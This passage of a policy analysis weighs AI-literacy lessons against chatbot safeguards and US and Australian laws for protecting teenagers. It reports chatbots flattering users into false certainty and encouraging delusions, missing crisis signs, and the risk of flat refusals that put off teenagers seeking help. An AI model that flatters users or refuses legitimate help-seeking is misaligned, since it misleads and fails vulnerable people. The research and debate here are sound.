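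The evidence for child-resistant packaging was once at a similar stage. Researchers knew how many children could open a container in a test before they knew how many lives the packaging would save. But those tests used real children, and the link between opening a bottle and swallowing the pills was fairly direct. It is much harder to predict how a chatbot's reply will affect what a depressed 15-year-old does next. A safeguard could also do harm, for example if parents relied on alerts that never came and watched their child less closely.

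Companies could learn more about how their safeguards affect users. OpenAI switched on the new features for teenagers gradually, so for a while some had them and others did not. If it had chosen at random who got them first, independent researchers could have surveyed both groups and compared how lonely or distressed they were, and how many had told an adult about a serious problem. A company with hundreds of millions of users could detect quite small differences in outcomes like these.

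## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

Until researchers run trials that measure harm from chatbots, evidence from older dangers is the best guide to what lessons and safeguards can do. For each danger, the table lists a leading test of a safety lesson and the closest comparable product or rule.

| Lesson | Best evidence | Effect on behaviour | Product or rule | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
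| Refusing drugs | Kentucky schools, followed to age 20 | None | None tested | – |
| Abstaining from sex | Randomised, 2,057 teenagers | None | Funding for IUDs and implants | 6.4% fewer teenage births |
| Resisting pressure to smoke | Randomised, 40 school districts | None | 20% price rise | 8.6% fewer start |
| Not vaping | Randomised, 40 schools | Odds 65% lower after a year | British ban on sales to under-18s | Vaping still rose |
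| Avoiding poisons (stickers) | Controlled trial, 1,126 families | None | Child-resistant packaging | Up to 45% fewer deaths from prescription medicines |
| Swimming | Case-control study | Risk of drowning 88% lower (3% to 99%) | Pool fences | Risk 73% lower |
| Leaving guns alone | Randomised, 226 children | 39% touched a gun, compared with 67% | Storage laws | 17% fewer accidental deaths, nearly all due to Florida |
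| Driving | Randomised, about 16,000 pupils | No fewer crashes | Graduated licensing | 19% fewer crashes, some perhaps only postponed |
| Mindfulness | Randomised, 84 schools | No effect on depression | None tested | – |
| Online safety | Randomised, 14 schools | No clear change | Web filters | Less exposure to sexual content |
| Using chatbots critically | Not randomised, 116 pupils | 52% used a vague prompt, compared with 67% | Safety instructions for the chatbot | Failures in simulated chats fell from 43% to 25% |

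The table favours rigorous tests over successful programmes, so it leaves out KiVa and Life Skills Training, which did better than most of these lessons. Lessons are also hard to compare with products and rules. Researchers tested most of the lessons in controlled trials but judged most of the products and rules by comparing places, years or families, which can exaggerate a benefit.

Even so, packaging clearly worked better than stickers, and licensing rules probably worked better than driving lessons. Swimming lessons and fences look about equally effective, and the Australian vaping course has a better record than Britain's sales ban.

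### Knowledge and behaviour

Most of these lessons taught children something, but few changed what they did. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) found the same in health, environmental and other programmes, mostly unrelated to schools. It grouped meta-analyses by what each programme had tried to change, then averaged the effects on behaviour. The last column below converts some of these averages into percentages, assuming that half of people would have behaved as hoped without a programme.

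| What the programme tried to change | Average odds ratio | Share who behave as hoped |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | 0.80 | 44% |
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 53% |
| General skills, such as self-control | 1.23 | 55% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 59% |
| Practised skills for a particular behaviour | 1.99 | 67% |
| Ideas about what other people do | 2.20 | 69% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 73% |
| How easy the behaviour is | 4.89 | 83% |

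Surveys can make knowledge look more useful than it is. People who know more about money tend to manage it better, with a correlation of 0.29, but the correlation falls to 0.09 when researchers measure behaviour at a later date than knowledge. Some people probably learn about money by managing it. Children who use chatbots carefully may likewise have learned about them through careful use, so a survey linking knowledge to careful use wouldn't show how much a lesson would help.

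The low score for legal penalties may not count against regulation, because it depends on how Albarracín and colleagues sorted the policies. They give a tax on pollution as an example of a legal penalty but count a tax on alcohol as a change in access, with an odds ratio of 5.92. A law that punished teenagers for using chatbots would be a penalty in this sense, while one that made safe settings the default would be closer to a change in access, the category with the largest effects.

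In the children's trials too, practice and correcting beliefs about other people worked better than giving information. Children who rehearsed what to do on finding a gun were more likely to do it, and pupils who learned that few of their classmates drank were less likely to drink. But practice in refusing alcohol did not reduce drinking, and *Take Charge of Your Life*, which tried to correct beliefs about peers, was followed by more drinking. Practice may help mainly when a child already wants to do what she is practising, as with swimming.

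### How quickly effects fade

*How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) collected 87 randomised trials of programmes for children, covering reading, maths, social skills and risky behaviour. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations when the programmes ended, 0.21 after 6 to 12 months and 0.07 after one to two years. Of 199 effects that started above 0.20, only 37 had not shrunk by the one-year follow-up.

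Their best prediction for the follow-up at 6 to 12 months is:

later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at the end of the programme

An effect of 0.30 would therefore fall to about 0.20. The 0.06 represents benefits that the first test missed. Watts and colleagues suggest halving the initial effect as a rough guess. They compared programmes by length, age group, subject and other features, but found little that helped predict which effects would last.

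Programmes against substance use were the exception, as their average effect did not shrink over those months, perhaps because drug use becomes more common as children get older. *Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains*, a meta-analysis of programmes for whole classes in secondary schools, also found small lasting benefits for wellbeing, aggression and sexual health, though not for bullying. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the effects of a new AI lesson would fade, though they might last.

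### Protection that needs no action

Haddon's case for passive protection also applies to nutrition. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (Adams, Mytton and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of getting folic acid, which helps prevent birth defects, to women who are trying to conceive. One is a leaflet recommending supplements. A woman has to see the leaflet, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. If a fifth of women drop out at each of the five steps, only 33 in 100 benefit. The other way is to add folic acid to flour, so a woman only has to keep eating bread. If a fifth stop doing that, 80 in 100 still benefit.

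The dropout rate is invented, but the reasoning fits pool fences and child-resistant caps. It also fits safeguards that failed because they still relied on someone to act, such as the caps that grandparents left off and the parental controls that few families used. Other safeguards failed because children could get around them. For example, a ban on flavoured cigarettes led some teenagers to switch to menthol.

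### Where AI differs from earlier dangers

Unlike swallowing bleach, using chatbots has real benefits. In *What I want my kids to know about GenAI*, a University of Pittsburgh guide for parents, Silva (2026) is enthusiastic about people with disabilities using them and compares AI to the car. Cars gave people access to jobs, education and healthcare, but were especially dangerous before federal safety regulation began in the 1960s.

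Few adults therefore want teenagers to avoid AI completely and permanently, so the trials of abstinence and drug refusal are a poorer guide than those of driving, swimming and contraception, which aimed to make an activity safer. Crude safeguards on AI also have a drawback that child-resistant caps on bleach do not, because teenagers lose something when a filter blocks innocent questions.

Some harms from chatbots also come from a false belief rather than a desire. A boy who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can safely take wants the right answer, so if he learns that chatbots can get doses wrong, he has good reason to check the packet. By contrast, a boy who wants to get drunk may drink even if he knows all about alcohol. This difference is perhaps the best reason to expect more from AI lessons than from drug lessons. The low average effect of programmes that target beliefs doesn't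 rule out a larger effect from AI lessons, because many of those programmes tried to change behaviour that people had other reasons to keep.

There is some evidence that learning about AI helps people judge when to trust it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But they had not gained this knowledge through the study, so other differences between people may explain the result. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which AI lessons tailored to a particular audience helped people judge how far to trust a system.

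The difference is smaller for emotional dependence. Silva tells children that chatbots aren't their friends, but people often grow attached to a chatbot even though they know it is a machine.

### A product that adapts to the child

Unlike a cigarette, which is the same for every smoker, a chatbot gives replies that depend on what the child has just said. Many chatbots agree with their users too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) explains that this comes partly from training chatbots on human ratings, because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The paper also summarises a study in which a chatbot that fully took the user's side made people trust it more and left them less willing to repair their relationships with other people.

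Warning children about flattery is an obvious response. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how much such a warning could help. Their simulated user begins 50% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she states a view and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Some replies are impartial, and in the rest the chatbot picks or invents whatever best supports the view she just stated. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to weigh evidence.

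If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each item supporting a view multiplies her odds that it is true by 1.5. After seeing twelve more items for the view than against it, she goes from 50% to over 99% sure. When every reply was flattery, users who assumed impartiality became at least 99% sure of the false answer in about half of the conversations. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened.

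Chandra and colleagues then tried the equivalent of a lesson and a safeguard. In the lesson, the user knew that the chatbot might flatter her and worked out how often it did. In the safeguard, the chatbot could state only true facts, though it could still choose the ones that suited her. Both made users less likely to become sure of a false answer, but even together they did not eliminate the problem. Informed users quickly caught a chatbot that flattered them most of the time. When it flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies, they still became sure of the false answer more often than users of an impartial chatbot did. Informed users also found flattery harder to detect when the chatbot stuck to true facts.

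The simulation involved no real people, so it cannot show how much a warning would help a 14-year-old. It does show that a person can be misled without reasoning badly, and a lesson in critical thinking might not prevent that. Similarly, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two real users whose chatbots had encouraged their delusions, came to suspect that the chatbots were flattering them, yet their delusions continued. The result for true facts also means that a company has to reduce the flattery itself, because making its chatbot more accurate would not be enough.

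A chatbot's tone can mislead people too. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed more often with wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one, even though they could check the facts.

### Who gains least from lessons

Lessons may also do least for the children who most need protection. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 systematic reviews and found that measures that require little effort from people, such as smoke-free laws and housing support, reduced health inequality most consistently. Some school and self-management programmes did less for poorer people, who may have less time or money to follow advice. Education could work well when designers tailored it to disadvantaged groups.

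These reviews compared people by income and similar measures, and Hayre and colleagues rated only three of the 35 as high quality. They offer little direct evidence about lonely or depressed teenagers. But in the British trial of mindfulness lessons, pupils already at high risk of mental health problems had worse depression scores if their school taught the course. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children with worse relationships and more anxiety tended to prefer the warmer chatbot. A lesson that helps the average pupil could therefore miss many of the pupils most likely to be harmed.

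Software is also easier to change than the products behind most earlier dangers. A new car safety feature reaches most drivers only when they replace their cars, whereas OpenAI can change how ChatGPT treats millions of teenagers within weeks. Updates can make a product less safe just as quickly. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline less often after its teen version launched than before, so a safeguard that passed a test last year may not pass it now.

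### The case for education

A child can apply a lesson about AI to every product she uses, while no built-in safeguard covers all of them. She can apply it in a companion app whose maker built no safeguards, on a friend's adult account and with whatever replaces chatbots in five years.

This advantage depends on children applying a lesson in situations it didn't cover, and there is a little evidence that they can. In the French workshop, Clerc and colleagues had pupils practise on tasks from other subjects, yet the pupils did better with vague prompts in the science test. It is much harder to say whether they would apply the same habits to a companion chatbot late at night, six months later.

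Lessons also avoid some problems that safeguards cause. A school can teach a 14-year-old without asking millions of adults for a selfie or an identity card to prove their age. It doesn't need a law restricting a chatbot's answers, and such a law could also block lawful and useful information. Nor does it need a company's cooperation, so it can start teaching before a law passes and continue if a court strikes the law down.

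Lessons and safeguards may also help each other. Adams and colleagues suggest that publicity about adding folic acid to flour could lead more women to read the leaflet. Similarly, a chatbot's crisis message may work better if a teenager has already learned at school what happens when she calls the number it gives.

Lessons could also weaken support for stronger measures. *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis* describes research in which people who heard about a policy that nudged households towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI lessons reduce support for safeguards in the same way. If they do, even effective lessons could indirectly leave children less safe.

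### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of 100,000 teenagers, or 2,000, would come to serious harm through chatbots in a year if nobody did anything.

A lesson reaches 90% of them and at first cuts their risk by 20%. On average over the year, half of that effect lasts:

harm prevented = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 180 teenagers

A safeguard covers 60% of the harm, because the rest happens on products that don't have it or that mistake the teenager for an adult. It fails in half of the cases it covers:

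harm prevented = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 600 teenagers

The safeguard prevents more than three times as much harm as teaching does, even though it fails half the time and misses 40% of the harm. Different assumptions can reverse this result.

| Assumption changed | Lesson prevents | Safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 600 |
| The lesson's effect doesn't fade | 360 | 600 |
| The lesson cuts risk by 65% and doesn't fade | 1,170 | 600 |
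| Half of the harm falls on teenagers the lesson doesn't help | 90 | 600 |
| The lesson also makes teenagers use chatbots 12% more | −14 | 600 |
| The safeguard covers only 2% of the harm | 180 | 20 |
| The safeguard fails in 90% of cases | 180 | 120 |

The 2% is the share of American teenagers on Snapchat who had linked their account to a parent's. A parental control that so few families use would do less good than even a weak lesson. The 65% is roughly what the Australian vaping course achieved, and an AI lesson that worked as well would do much more good than that control.

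If the other assumptions stay fixed, the lesson outperforms the safeguard when the safeguard covers less than 18% of the harm, when it fails more than 85% of the time, or when the lesson's initial effect is above 67%. The real baseline is unknown, but the assumed 2% does not affect the ranking because it multiplies both results.

If harm rises in proportion to chatbot use, an increase in use of about 11% is enough to cancel the lesson's whole benefit, much as getting licences earlier offset the benefit of driving lessons.

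The ranking may also vary by harm. For wrong answers in homework, a lesson might have a larger effect and a safeguard might catch less. The reverse seems more likely for a teenager in a suicidal crisis.

With the original numbers, if the lesson and the safeguard work independently, 1,274 teenagers would be harmed with both in place (2,000 × 0.91 × 0.70). That is 126 fewer than with the safeguard alone. If a government then dropped the safeguard because schools were teaching the lesson, another 546 teenagers would be harmed.

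## Current proposals measured against the evidence

None of the main proposals before the US Congress would abolish chatbot safeguards on the grounds that schools now teach AI literacy. Legislators are mostly arguing about what to add. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) reports nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, as well as several federal ones. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund.

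| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI education | Promotes AI lessons and teacher training | Signed April 2025 |
| Safeguard Kids Act | Lets schools spend existing grants on AI literacy and counselling | Introduced July 2026 |
| AWARE Act | Has a federal agency publish advice on using chatbots | Included in the KIDS Act |
| California's SB 243 | Requires reminders and crisis referrals | In force since January 2026 |
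| CHATBOT Act | Requires parental consent, family accounts and protective defaults | Senate committee approved it, August 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms | House passed it, June 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | Creates a duty of care towards children | Senate committee approved it, August 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Requires age checks and bans companion chatbots for minors | Senate committee approved it, April 2026 |

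Any federal bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The Record described KOSA as unlikely to pass before the November elections but as having some chance in the short session after them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its lead sponsors, hoped to complete a wider package by the end of the year, but IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz as apparently reluctant to back it. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that state legislatures have moved faster.

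### Paying for AI lessons

President Trump's April 2025 order set up a White House task force on AI education, created a national AI competition for pupils and told the Education Department to favour AI training for teachers when it awards grants. Its main aim is to prepare young Americans to use and build AI. The order may well achieve that, because lessons teach pupils a lot about AI, but there is no evidence that it will make them safer.

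The Safeguard Kids Act focuses more on safety. Its sponsor, Senator Rick Scott of Florida, wants pupils to stop using chatbots as therapists. In *AI is here. We need to protect and prepare America's kids*, Scott (2026) cites a Brown University study that identified 15 ethical risks when chatbots discuss mental health, including false empathy and poor handling of crises. The bill would let schools spend federal grants they already receive on AI literacy and specialised counselling. Scott argues that parents and teachers know their children best and should choose the programmes locally.

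The counselling is probably the more useful half of this bill. Mental health lessons for whole classes did almost nothing for depression in the largest trials, but the British workshop for teenagers who signed up did help. A counsellor also gives a lonely pupil someone else to talk to, while a lesson only tells her to find someone.

The bill involves no new spending, which Scott presents as an advantage. But schools would pay for AI lessons from grants that can also fund other work, such as preventing bullying and drug use, so a school that buys the lessons will have less for those. Dropping an anti-bullying programme backed by a good trial to pay for an untested AI course would probably be a mistake. Congress could reduce that risk by paying for trials of AI lessons before schools buy them widely.

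The AWARE Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, publish educational resources on using chatbots responsibly. The closest precedents are the national campaigns against smoking and drugs, whose results ranged from a probable benefit to possible harm. Those campaigns put advertisements in front of teenagers, whereas people have to look for a page on a government website. The parents who do are probably already among the more careful ones.

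The advice might still be useful if it gave parents something to do once. A parent who reads how to link her son's ChatGPT account to her own can do it that evening, but a boy told to "think critically" has to remember to do so in every conversation. The St Louis contraception project similarly used a short explanation to help women choose a method that then worked for years. The AWARE Act is cheap enough to be worth trying on that basis, although the case for it relies on analogy.

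### Education first and education alone

ITIF wants more digital literacy but does not say it is enough. It argues that children generally do not develop deductive reasoning and a grasp of long-term consequences until about 15 or 16, and that parental controls should compensate until then. It also supports crisis referrals, industry standards and clearer rules for chatbots that offer professional services. It advises against age checks for all users, bans for minors, mandatory time limits and rules against sycophancy. This approach would rely mostly on parents and voluntary standards to protect children.

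According to ITIF, the American Psychological Association calls AI literacy an "imperative" skill for children and teenagers. The association also wants safeguards in AI products. Its June 2025 health advisory asked companies to set protective defaults for young people and limit simulated relationships.

The Brookings Institution's *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026) concludes that, on the current path, generative AI's risks to students outweigh its benefits. It makes 12 recommendations under three headings, "prosper", "prepare" and "protect", and says that all three have to work together. The recommendations include teaching AI literacy to pupils, teachers and parents, regulating educational AI, and redesigning platforms around children's mental health.

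Fairplay, an American campaign group, wants schools to stop using generative AI products for five years to test whether the products are safe and help pupils learn. Fairplay's *Childhood Made by Humans* says that if the products fail, schools should not use them at all. Asking for evidence before a school buys a product is reasonable, but a pause would also prevent promising lessons like the French workshop. It would not stop pupils from using chatbots at home, where much of the danger is.

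Neither Scott nor any of these groups argues that education alone is enough. Nor does Common Sense Media, which publishes AI lessons but calls chatbots unsafe for children. But if legislators keep funding lessons while the bills on products stall, education could become the main protection without anyone defending that policy.

### Reminders and crisis referrals

SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots in California to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. ITIF lists eight other states with similar approaches to crises: Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Washington and Iowa.

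The case for the reminders is weak. Nobody has shown that a pop-up reduces dependence, and a girl who chats for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour mark. ITIF compares warning labels to the cookie banners that most people click through without reading. ITIF is probably right about labels in general, although more specific warnings have sometimes helped.

The case for requiring crisis referrals is stronger, because companion chatbots have often failed to offer any help. A legal duty also covers small companies that might otherwise never have set up a referral procedure. But the procedure only works if the chatbot recognises a crisis, and in the SAFE-Teen tests chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicide risk.

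SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and stating how many referrals they issued. These reports might help to show how well the procedures work, but a referral count is hard to interpret without knowing how many users were in crisis. A company that reports 10,000 referrals could have referred most of 11,000 users in crisis, or only a small share of 100,000. The state would learn more if independent testers also measured what share of simulated crises each chatbot recognised and how often it offered a hotline to someone who didn't need one.

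Requiring crisis referrals is sensible and inexpensive, but its effectiveness is unproven. The requirement also has little effect on privacy, since a company can show the same referral to adults and children without checking anyone's age.

### Parental controls

The CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents oversee their children's chatbot use. Children under 13 would need such an account, and teenagers would need a parent's consent to use a chatbot. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists 18 supporting groups, including the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and several conservative organisations. The sponsors say they want to put parents in charge instead of technology companies. AASA, which represents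 school superintendents, generally supports the bill but is waiting for a full Senate vote before deciding whether to endorse it, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

Voluntary parental controls do little good if few parents use them, and the most useful part of the bill addresses this. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026), the company would have to lock the safety settings at their most protective level for a teenager whose account is not part of a family account. The teenager would still be protected if a parent did nothing after giving consent.

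Fixed settings could reach many more teenagers than voluntary controls. At Snapchat's rate of 2%, voluntary controls would protect 20 of every 1,000 teenagers. If a company knew that 80% of its teenage users were minors (an invented figure), fixed settings would cover 800. The benefit would depend on the quality of the safeguards, but even a mediocre safeguard would do more good by covering 800 teenagers than an excellent one covering 20.

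Strict settings and consent rules also give teenagers a reason to lie about their age. A 15-year-old whose parents refuse consent may register as an adult and lose the protections meant for teenagers. A bill that required safe defaults but not parental consent would remove part of that incentive. The House moved in this direction when it dropped a requirement for verifiable parental consent from the KIDS Act's provisions on safeguards and parental tools.

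Cruz says companies would have to refer suicidal children to crisis resources and, if the child had a family account, notify the parent. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that parents could also limit time and switch off notifications and rewards. OpenAI's alerts have failed in tests, so a law that requires alerts also needs a way to check that they work.

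The CHATBOT Act would have the National Science Foundation study how chatbots affect children's mental health and relationships. It would also have GAO, the audit agency that reviewed D.A.R.E., report on whether the family settings are effective. That report would be most useful if GAO measured what happened to children as well as how many families had accounts.

Some children would lose privacy under parental oversight. ITIF objects that the bill would have companies collect logs of children's conversations, and points out that many young people ask chatbots about matters they feel unable to raise at home, such as sexuality or their health. A gay 16-year-old with hostile parents could be worse off if those parents could read the questions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects more broadly that the bill would impose a single style of parenting (Mullin,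 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

An alert that a teenager may be suicidal can warn a parent while revealing much less than a log of the conversation. No published study appears to show that logs protect children better than alerts. An alert can still do harm if the parent is the cause of the danger, so companies would need another adult to contact in those cases.

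Among these proposals, the CHATBOT Act's protective defaults have some of the best support from other fields, because they require the least from families. The evidence for relying on the family accounts that the bill's sponsors emphasize is much weaker.

### A duty to design for safety

The House passed the KIDS Act, which combines 12 earlier bills, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. It would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs and alcohol, and some other harms. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would also require new parental controls, including for chatbots. Its sponsor, Brett Guthrie, called it a milestone but not the end of the work.

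This bill includes a version of KOSA, but Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) confirms that the House version leaves out the duty of care, meaning a general legal duty to prevent harm to children. ITIF writes as if the bill contained that duty. The Senate's KOSA includes it, covering harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*.

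Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, says it lets states pass stricter laws, including a duty of care. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, worries that companies could use a weak federal standard as a defense when families sue them. Both could be right, depending on how courts treat a company that followed the federal rule and still harmed a child.

It is unclear how much KOSA would do about chatbots. Liu says it covers services such as social media, online games, messaging and video streaming, and most of the debate has been about those. Still, the main harms from chatbots, including emotional dependence and bad advice in a crisis, are closer to the Senate's list than to the House's.

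The law requiring child-resistant packaging worked, and it is the best precedent for requiring companies to make products safer. But it came with a test, so a manufacturer could find out whether a container passed before selling it. A duty to take reasonable care has no such test, so a company might not learn whether it had complied until a court decided. The lack of a test has some benefits, since a company cannot design its product to pass one and ignore every other danger.

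The uncertainty also affects what companies let people say and read. ITIF expects platforms that fear lawsuits to remove helpful as well as harmful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech". The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, warns that the resulting censorship would most affect LGBTQ+ and disabled young people, according to K-12 Dive.

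The House bill has similar critics. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the government may take action against people who use a service to cause harm but may not redesign the service. EFF's *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messages.

The worry about overblocking is reasonable. A company afraid of being sued may well prefer a flat refusal to a careful conversation, even though Cha and colleagues describe the risk that this puts off a teenager who needs help. A narrower duty might avoid some of this. For example, a law could require companies to test their chatbots on realistic crises, count unhelpful refusals as failures, publish the failure rates and lower the worst ones. Courts might still object to a government deciding what a good answer is.

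Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in July 2026 that would require chatbot safety assessments of this kind. Fairplay backs a People-First Chatbot Bill on the principle that chatbots are products, and that companies should be held responsible for the harm their chatbots do, as they would be for a faulty airbag. This approach lets companies choose how to make their chatbots safe, but proving that a conversation caused a suicide is much harder than proving that an airbag failed to inflate.

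The evidence from packaging supports a duty that inspectors can test. It only partly supports KOSA's general duty, and it lends less support to the House's "reasonable policies" requirement, which a company might satisfy by writing a document.

The definitions in these laws will determine which companies they affect. ITIF wants to separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, and it praises a revised bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, for sorting chatbots into tiers. Exempting ChatGPT would leave a serious gap, because children confide in general-purpose chatbots too and one of the best-known lawsuits over a teenager's suicide concerns ChatGPT, though exempting a shop's customer service bot seems harmless. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to get states to word laws so that some of the companies' main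 products are exempt.

ITIF also opposes rules against sycophancy. It argues that the term is vague, that users like agreeable chatbots, and that only 9% of the answers in one Anthropic study were sycophantic. The vagueness is a real problem because a judge cannot easily tell sycophancy from politeness. The other two points are weaker. People may prefer a chatbot that misleads them, which is part of the danger. And in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, flattery in as few as 10% of replies made users more likely to become sure of something false.

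### Age checks and a ban on companions

The GUARD Act would keep everyone under 18 away from companion chatbots. Its lead sponsor is Josh Hawley, a Republican, and its co-sponsors include three Democrats. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously while parents who had lost children watched.

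The substitute text that Hawley offered, U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), sets out how the ban would work:

1. Anyone who wanted to use an AI companion would need an account.
2. On the day the law took effect, companies would freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved that they were an adult.
3. A stated birthday would not count as proof. An identity document would, and so would a bank, phone or app-store account whose owner had already shown one. Companies could also use another "commercially reasonable" method.
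4. Companies would shut out users they found to be minors and check adults again from time to time.

A company could pay up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill would also fine companies that knowingly or recklessly offered any chatbot, companion or not, that engaged minors in sexual conversation or urged them to kill themselves. Congress could pass this part without the ban.

The bill defines a companion broadly. A chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction, but it could meet that requirement by engaging in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT might therefore qualify when a user tells it about her divorce. If it did, a very large number of adults would have to prove their age. Civil liberties and privacy groups have criticised the wording as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would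 bar minors from interacting with AI*. However, a company could avoid the age checks by making its chatbot less like a friend, which might help children more than the checks would.

The effect of a ban depends on three things:

share of harm prevented = share of harm on covered services × share of minors kept out × share who don't move to something equally risky

Suppose a ban covered the apps that cause 50% of the harm, its age checks excluded 80% of the teenagers who use them, and 60% of those excluded stayed off equally risky apps. The ban would then prevent 24% of the harm. If three quarters of the excluded teenagers moved to an equally risky app, it would prevent only 10%. These percentages are invented. The first depends on how the ban defines the apps it covers, and the second on how well the age checks work. Nobody knows the third, even for the teenagers whom Character.AI has already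 excluded.

Tobacco rules such as Needham's give some support for an age limit that sellers enforce. A website can check age more consistently than a shopkeeper, but a teenager can reach a foreign website more easily than a shop in another town.

ITIF rejects the comparison between chatbots and cigarettes because every cigarette is harmful but not every chatbot is. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban for all minors, but a weaker one to limits that loosen with age, such as those for new drivers, since cars are useful too. The CHATBOT Act, which treats children under 13 and teenagers differently, is closer to that model than the GUARD Act, which gives a 17-year-old the same rights as a 7-year-old.

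Age checks burden everyone. Some adults have no identity document, and others will not want to connect their name to private conversations. The bill limits how much data companies may collect and forbids them to share it, but the documents they do collect could still leak. A law can also lead to age checks without explicitly requiring them. Mullin argues that platforms will start checking ages under the KIDS Act because they could be liable for users they should have known were minors.

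Estimating age from a face is less intrusive, and ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds, a figure from Yoti, which sells the service. According to Yoti's reports, this is the share of those teenagers whom the software estimated to be under 25. A website that used 25 as its threshold would stop nearly all teenagers but also ask many people in their early twenties for further proof of age.

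A ban would also cut off teenagers who use companion chatbots for support. ITIF cites research in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and stresses that chatbots are available at night and in places without therapists. But companion chatbots have done so badly in crisis tests that the average teenager would probably lose little help, though the loss might be serious for a teenager who has no one else. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which ITIF describes as a similar ban.

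The evidence partly supports keeping children away from sexual and romantic AI companions, but it is too limited to justify a ban that might also cover general-purpose chatbots.

### Australia's age limit

Australia has set a national age limit for a related product, social media. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

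That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been duplicates or out of use. The figure shows that companies can act quickly when they face large fines, but not how many children opened new accounts with a false age, moved to other services or became happier. ITIF says children often get round such bans. To judge this one, researchers need to compare children's sleep, mood and contact with strangers before and after it, and allow for trends that had already begun.

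The limit does not apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Separate Australian codes, in force since March 2026, require companies to stop companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to harm themselves. The codes leave children free to use the chatbots for other things, so children lose less if the codes don't work. The codes still depend on companies knowing which users are children.

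### A child flag on devices

ITIF proposes that phones and computers let parents turn on a "child flag" when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block users who had it. Parents would set the flag once, and companies could identify children without checking every adult or asking anyone for an identity document.

The flag would not satisfy the GUARD Act, because its absence does not prove that a user is an adult. It would also miss a child who borrows her brother's laptop or whose parents don't turn the flag on, and Snapchat's experience suggests that many parents might not. More parents would probably do so if the device asked every buyer whether it was for a child, instead of leaving the option in a menu.

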